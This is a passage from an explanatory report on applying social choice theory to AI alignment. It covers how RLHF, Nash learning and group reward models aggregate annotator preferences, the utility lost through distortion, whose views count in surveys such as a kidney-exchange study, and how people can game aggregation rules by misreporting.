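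Procaccia and colleagues prevent this by representing answers as points in a space and weighting each answer by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original, so the two together count for about as much as the original did alone. In the example, if a, b and c start with equal weights and the copies take weight only from b, then b stays first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a close enough copy hardly changes any score under these weights, provided that annotators value similar answers similarly and the data contain enough comparisons of every pair.

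The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-copies of descriptions, the standard reward model's highest average score moved from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores stayed roughly the same. They don't claim to know how often copies cause problems in practice. The developer also has to choose the space of possible answers and a way to measure distance in it, much as a relative utilitarian has to decide which options belong to X.

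### How much average utility is lost

Gölz and colleagues ask how far a training method can fall short of the highest average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and that all users choose between answers according to the noisy probabilities given above, with the same β. They again measure the shortfall by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

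Suppose a chatbot has 100 users and two possible answers, a and b, and β = 5. For 19 users, answer a has a utility of 1 and answer b has 0. For the other 81, answer a has 0 and answer b has 0.1. The average utility is 0.19 for answer a and 0.081 for answer b. The 19 users pick answer a 99% of the time, and the 81 pick answer b 62% of the time, so answer b wins 50.5% of all comparisons. The reward model therefore ranks answer b first, although it gives users less than half the average utility of answer a.

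This happens because choice probabilities level off. A gain of 0.1 raises a user's chance of picking an answer by 12 percentage points above a coin toss, while a gain of 1, which is ten times as large, raises it by only 49 points. The bounds therefore grow with β. For large β they are roughly as follows:

| | Chatbot may give any answer | Chatbot must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
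| Pooled reward model | Between β and β²/4 | Exponential in β, or no limit |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | β/2 | β/2 |

For a similar model, the 2026 bound on the Borda count from the previous section grows only in proportion to β.

The last column matters because developers normally limit how far training can move a chatbot from the original language model. Suppose there are three answers and β = 5 again. For 97.5% of users, a is worth 0.2, b nothing and c 1. For the other 2.5%, b is worth 1 and the others nothing. Answer c is the best, but the original model almost never produces it, and the limit keeps it rare. That leaves a, with an average utility of 0.195, and b, with 0.025. Users prefer a to b in 71% of comparisons. But if nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, the reward model scores a and b by how often each beats c. Answer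 a does so 3.0% of the time and b 3.1%, because the small minority strongly prefers b to c. The chatbot therefore learns to give answer b, which has about an eighth of a's average utility.

Gölz and colleagues base their exponential bound on cases like this one, where annotators compare answers very different from those the chatbot usually gives. They leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers match the chatbot's usual ones. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large. They also find that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF. The Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where users compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, fits the same Bradley–Terry model, so its top chatbot may be much less useful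 on average than the best one.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the probability that a random annotator would prefer one answer to another, rather than a score for each answer. The aim of training is to find a strategy for answering that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other strategy. Such a strategy always exists if the chatbot can randomise its answers. It is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose an answer and the annotators decide who wins.

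Social choice theorists have known the resulting rule since the 1960s as maximal lotteries. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery if indifferent annotators pick at random. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it. Adding near-copies of an answer doesn't change the outcome, and the rule satisfies a probabilistic version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several answers.

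The guarantee in the table follows from one inequality. With β = 5, the share of users who pick x over y is at most ½ + 1.25U(x) − 0.49U(y), where U is average utility. Nash learning wins at least half of its comparisons with the best available alternative, so 1.25U(Nash) must be at least 0.49U(best), and the best alternative has at most about 2.5 times the average utility of Nash learning. The argument still works when training has to stay close to the original model, because the alternatives must then stay close to it too. In the example with three answers, Nash learning picks a.

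Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested both approaches on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons of favourite colours. In the first population, two people in five rank red first, green second and blue third, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

| Population | RLHF | Maximal lottery method |
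|---|---|---|
| Majority for blue, three colours | Red | Blue |
| Same people, without green | Blue | Blue |
| Cycle among three colours | One colour, by chance | About a third each |

In the experiment, training a real network gave the results the theory predicts, but the network only had to choose among three words, a much simpler task than writing essays for millions of users. The paper also summarises earlier work comparing Nash learning with RLHF.

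Nash learning is still a form of majority rule. In the example with 100 users it gives answer b, as RLHF does, and in the running example it gives A. A permanent minority of 49% therefore never gets its way, whereas under random dictatorship it would get its way 49% of the time. A distortion of β/2 is the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, but for β = 10 it still allows a fivefold loss.

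### Separate models for groups

A developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can fit a reward model to each group and combine the scores with an explicit formula. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues warned that RLHF may follow a majority group and ignore a minority, and proposed MaxMin-RLHF as an alternative.

In the running example, stakeholders 1 and 2 could form one group and stakeholder 3 another. If nobody makes mistakes, the first group's scores for A, B and C are t, 0 and −t, and the second group's are −t, 0 and t. The penalty on large scores determines t. Adding the scores, with double weight for the larger group, puts A first, as the pooled model does. Maximin picks B, because B is the only answer that neither group scores below 0.

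Separate models let the developer choose the formula, but they don't supply the information the formula needs. B's utilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for the first two stakeholders are lost, because error-free comparisons show only that B comes second. Maximin also requires comparing utility levels between groups, but adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change the probabilities in that group's Bradley–Terry model. In this example, the penalty makes each group's scores average 0 for technical convenience, so the averages don't show who is worse off.

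Siththaranjan and colleagues have a method for cases where nobody recorded the groups. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and a wide distribution is a sign that annotators disagree. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots, and how often it identified the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

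| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row uses the score at the bottom 1% of each answer's distribution. This nearly halves the rate of harmful choices compared with giving each answer a single score, but lowers accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The researchers used real data, but they tested the reward models on ready-made pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot with them. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that applied methods often treat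 judgements about a specific norm, such as harmlessness, as people's overall preferences.

Judging answers by their lowest scores is a very cautious social welfare function. It gives whoever likes an answer least something close to a veto. That makes sense when the objection is that the answer would help someone build a weapon. When annotators disagree about politics or religion, the rule favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, even if most people would find another answer much more useful.

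## Whose preferences are counted and how truthfully they are reported

A reward model learns only from the annotators a company happens to recruit, so a chatbot's other users have no influence on it. The rules in this report likewise take a list of stakeholders as given and assume that their answers are honest. A designer has to draw up that list and collect the answers before applying any rule.

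Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides this work into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them). He argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because any process for settling these questions already needs a list of participants and a way of counting them. In the United States, for example, men voted to give women the vote.

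### Who is asked

Relative utilitarianism can choose any of the three options in the running example if we change only the people we ask:

| People asked | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 0 | A |
| Stakeholders 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | B |
| Stakeholders 1 and 3, and someone who agrees with 3 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | C |

In a large survey, the outcome depends on the mix of respondents. Suppose every respondent has the preferences of either stakeholder 1 or stakeholder 3. A wins if fewer than a sixth of them are like stakeholder 3, B wins if the share is between a sixth and nine fourteenths, and C wins if it is higher. If 15% of the recruited respondents are like stakeholder 3 instead of 20%, the decision changes from B to A.

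Baum's main example is an autonomous vehicle that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. They gain from a quick journey, while nearly everyone else would benefit from lower energy use. In one study he cites, energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on the vehicle's programming. If the vehicle learns only from its occupants, nobody else affected by the pollution has standing.

Many of those affected cannot answer a survey. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and future generations and animals cannot answer at all. A designer who wants to include them must appoint someone to speak for them and decide how much weight to give that person's answers. Counting AI systems' preferences would raise a different problem, because someone could copy the systems until they outnumbered humans.

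Standing can also depend on how often people take part. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, so a small group could teach it to post obscenities by writing repeatedly. Baum suggests that giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

### How their views are measured

Suppose an environmentalist drives fast but thinks people should drive slowly. A vehicle programmed from recordings of her driving will go fast, while one programmed from her stated opinion will go slowly. Baum notes that one could argue that either method captures her true view.

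He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The estimated annual discount rates ranged from −6%, at which a later gain counts for more than an immediate one, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing. Some of this variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from the studies' methods.

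One proposed solution is to use the preferences people would have after careful reflection, as coherent extrapolated volition does. The designer would have to decide how long the reflection should last and whether people should reflect alone or together. Baum doubts that the results would always be better, and gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children.

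Some people also hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks that nobody may pollute heavily and another thinks that nobody may restrict driving, a measure of preference strength could give both views infinite weight, in opposite directions. Relative utilitarianism avoids this by limiting everyone's utilities to between 0 and 1. Baum would think this limit distorts what these people believe.

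### Kidneys and donated food

The most complete study of this kind concerns kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, first asked 100 people online which facts about patients an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age was the most popular answer, with 80 people for it and 10 against, but the researchers had mentioned age as an example and think this probably influenced the result. They kept age and two health attributes, and dropped less popular suggestions such as whether the patient had dependants.

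The researchers then described eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 online participants each compared all 28 pairs of types, giving 8,092 answers. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these answers and set the highest score, that of the young, healthy patient who rarely drank, at 1. The same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in remission scored 0.003.

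These scores show how predictable people's choices are. Freedman and colleagues point out that the scores don't imply that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second. The survey also had no question about whether two low-scoring patients should come before one high-scoring patient. The software therefore first maximizes the number of transplants, and uses the scores only to choose between equally large sets of transplants.

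In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients of the highest-scoring type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match, such as those where the patient has blood type O. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order had little effect.

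Only the order of the patient types affects the result, so the designer does not have to decide how much more one patient matters than another. Because every participant compared every pair, the Borda count would give the same order, as with the reward models. The result still depends on who the participants were. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange, and would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part.

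In the 412 Food Rescue project, described in *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee and colleagues did ask people with a direct stake. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible deliveries and decided how much weight each group should have, giving the largest share to the organisation's employees. This is fairer than letting the researchers choose the weights. But the researchers still had to decide who could help choose them, and a different mix of participants might have chosen different weights.

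### Asking the same question twice

Surveys like these usually ask each question once. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated every time with the patients and their details in a new order. In the larger of two studies, the 52 people whose answers were analysed gave their usual answer to the three easy ones at least 99% of the time, and to the three that divided the group 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six.

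People look more consistent in these figures than they would in a single retest. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her lapses are independent, two of her answers will differ about 24% of the time.

On the three hard comparisons, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. They also changed their minds more often when a model fitted to all their choices gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they had only a weak preference between those patients.

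Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate linear model to each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible comparisons. Models of different people agreed on 78%, although these were fitted to more data. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. When the researchers simulated someone who followed one rule perfectly, the models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

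A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The researchers divided them by how stable their answers were and by how similar their fitted models were from one session to the next. On both measures, 147 people were relatively stable and 153 were relatively unstable. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group, and its predictions for the unstable group grew worse over time in three of four tests.

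It is hard to know which answers a system should follow. Many participants with stable answers relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better, or they may have been tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle this and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients over several days, so professionals might be more consistent, and people's views might change more over several years.

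Random lapses often matter less to a group than to an individual. If 60% of people favour patient X over patient Y and everyone votes against their own preference 14% of the time, X still gets about 57% of the votes. But lapses can reverse the result if the majority lapses more often. If 55% favour X and lapse 20% of the time, while 45% favour Y and lapse 2% of the time, X gets only 45% of the votes. Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of individuals' answers, not of group decisions, so their data do not show how often such reversals happen.

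### What simple models leave out

A model can predict people's choices without representing how they make them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the public explained their choices between kidney patients. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, such as considering whether a patient had any children but not how many. A linear model that gives each child a fixed weight counts three children three times as much as one. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Thirteen thought AI might be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

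Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, answer part of this criticism. Their models learn a rule for each feature, such as reducing the number of children to "none" or "any", and then combine the results. On kidney decisions, these models were at least as accurate as earlier ones, and people can read and check the rules. This suggests that a fairly simple model can work if it has the right form. But no model can remove the instability in people's answers. If someone gives her usual answer to a hard question 86% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will still be wrong the other 14%.

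Surveys that require a choice also hide indecision, because they record a preference even where a person has none. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared language models with people on simplified allocation dilemmas that let both express indecision. Additional training on human answers brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often, but still not always in the right cases.

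### Gaining by misreporting

So far we have assumed that people try to answer honestly. In the running example, suppose stakeholder 1 says that B is worth 0 to her when it is really worth 0.9. B's total under relative utilitarianism falls from 2.2 to 1.3, and A wins with 2. She prefers A, so she benefits from lying. Any number below 0.7 would have had the same effect.

Stakeholder 3's utility falls from 0.5 to 0, and she can't undo the result by exaggerating in return. Even if she claims that B is as good as C, B's total is only 0 + 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. If everyone exaggerates, each person will report 0 or 1 for every option, and the rule becomes approval voting. The system then loses the information about strength of preference that was the reason for collecting utilities.

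Stakeholders can also gain by misreporting rankings. Under the Borda count, stakeholder 3 can make B tie with A by ranking B above C, as in the IIA example. She prefers B to A, so a random tie-break improves her prospects.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Suppose a rule selects one winner for every possible profile of rankings, and at least three options can win. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, a person can, in some profile, get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. With only two options, majority rule avoids the problem, since voting for the option you like less can never help you.

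The first step of one proof shows why the requirement of honesty is so demanding. Suppose x wins, and Ana then changes her ranking without moving anything from below x to above it. If no one can ever gain by misreporting, x must still win. If y won instead, there would be two cases. If Ana originally preferred y to x, she could have gained by reporting the new ranking from the start. If she originally preferred x to y, she still does, so she could now gain by reporting the old one. Many changes in people's rankings must therefore leave the result the same, and the rest of the proof shows that only a dictatorship meets this requirement. The Borda count violates it, because stakeholder 3 raised B into a tie with A without moving anything from below A to above it.

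Letting the rule use utilities and return lotteries helps only a little. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that, with at least three options, such a rule must be a random dictatorship if nobody can ever gain by misreporting and an option that is everyone's favourite is certain to win. A random dictatorship draws one person, with chances fixed in advance, and picks her favourite option, so it ignores everything else in people's utilities.

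A designer can get honest answers about strength of preference by giving up the second condition. The designer could draw one stakeholder and a probability p at random. The software would then compare B with a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and select whichever is better according to that stakeholder's reported utilities. Stakeholder 1 has no reason to report anything but 0.9, because if a false number changes the selection, she gets the option she likes less. However, this procedure may select C even when A is everyone's favourite. Using it only as an occasional check on relative utilitarianism would not deter Stakeholder 1 from lying. She gains 0.1 by lying under relative utilitarianism and loses much less on average under the check, so the check would have to replace relative utilitarianism about 94% of the time.

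### Averages and medians

The same kind of lie can skew Noothigattu and colleagues' summary model, because the model averages people's weights. In Feffer and colleagues' model of two camps, every weight vector has length 1, but a camp can still misreport how it weighs one feature against another.

Suppose 70% of people care only about the first of two features and 30% only about the second. Their honest weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), average to (0.7, 0.3), and the minority wins about 26% of disputes. If the majority instead reports (0.90, −0.43), as if it disliked what the minority wants, the average becomes (0.63, 0). The system then ignores the second feature, and the majority wins every dispute, whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues show that a stable pair of reports, in which neither group could gain by changing its own, does not always exist, but that when one does, the majority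 wins every dispute.

One possible remedy is to use the median of each weight instead of the average. Someone whose report is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. With a single weight, this removes the incentive to lie, provided that people always want the result to be as close as possible to their own view. With several weights, the incentive may remain, because the system's choices depend on the ratios between them. Suppose three people's true weights for two features are (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 2). The medians are 1 and 2. If the first person reports (2, 1), the medians become 2 and 2, and the system weighs the features equally, as she does.

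The median also does nothing for the minority, which still loses every dispute, whereas random dictatorship would let it win 30% of them.

How much misreporting matters depends on whom the designer asks. Moral Machine respondents had little reason to lie, because each was one of 1.3 million and would probably never encounter the vehicle. A charity that receives food has more to gain, and its answers have more influence in a group of a few dozen. The people with the best claim to take part, those with the most at stake, therefore often have the strongest reason to misreport. A designer can reduce this incentive by asking them about general types of case before anyone knows who will benefit, as Freedman and colleagues did with imaginary patients.

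### Preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, even when they are stable and honestly reported. A ranking records what someone would choose but leaves out her reasons. A utility function can represent her preferences only if she can always trade one value for another, such as dignity for years of life, but she may find them impossible to compare. Cruel preferences can also satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory, so the theory cannot determine which preferences deserve respect.

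They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these norms. Software that allocates kidneys, for example, might have to ignore a patient's criminal record even if most people would favour the patient without one. A person can reasonably want a hospital to ignore something that would sway her own choice. Freedman and colleagues' first survey was a step towards such norms, because it asked what a policy should consider before anyone chose between patients.

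Negotiation raises some of the same problems as aggregation. Someone has to decide who the relevant stakeholders are, and the stakeholders may misrepresent what they would accept. They also need a procedure for when they cannot agree. If every party has a veto, the default that applies without an agreement will tend to persist, as it does in bargaining. If a majority can decide, the designer still has to choose a voting rule.

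Norms also leave some decisions open. Two patients may be equal under every norm the hospital has accepted, and the software must still choose one. Norms could therefore rule out some options and considerations, and an aggregation rule could then choose among the remaining options.

### Where the moral choices go

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik argue that aggregating people's views "merely relocates" the moral choices a designer hoped to avoid. Their main example is a content moderation system that has to decide whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during a war. They list one consideration for removing it (the protection of children) and two for keeping it (its historical importance and its place in the public domain). If the system counts the considerations on each side, it keeps the photograph. If a single objection rules out an option, the system can neither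 keep the photograph nor remove it.

A designer might instead let the public decide the question. She would then have to decide who votes and whether a minority can veto the result, which are similar moral choices. She would also have to decide whether the question should be settled collectively at all. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that someone who objects to nudity should be able to have her own phone block such images, whatever other people think. They also question whether anonymity is always right in moral decisions, since a doctor's judgement may deserve special weight in a medical case.

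They want designers to state their assumptions openly and let others challenge and revise them, but they do not conclude that designers should stop aggregating people's views.

### Replies open to defenders

Defenders can point out that the alternatives face the same questions. A designer who programs a system to maximise welfare must decide whether animals and future generations count, and how to measure their welfare. Seth Baum accepts this and thinks these decisions can matter more than whether the system uses social choice.

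The defenders' main argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. He also leaves them a weaker version, that designers can't avoid imposing some of their own views but impose fewer if they ask others. He is more sceptical of the argument that many people make better moral decisions than one. To claim that they do, a defender needs a moral standard that doesn't come from the crowd, and a designer with such a standard could program the system to follow it directly.

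Aggregation is easier to defend when it is used more narrowly. In the kidney study, people's answers never reduced the number of transplants in a round of matching, and only the order of the patient types mattered. This protects the system from errors in the scores, but not from a survey that asked the wrong people. A patient with blood type O whose chances fell because of her age could still ask why 289 strangers had any say.

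A designer can also test how much her choices matter by running the same rule with different groups of respondents, different ways of asking and answers from different sessions. If the same option wins every time, she doesn't need to settle which version is right. In the running example, each of the three lists of people produced a different winner, so she would have to justify her choice of list on grounds other than the respondents' preferences.
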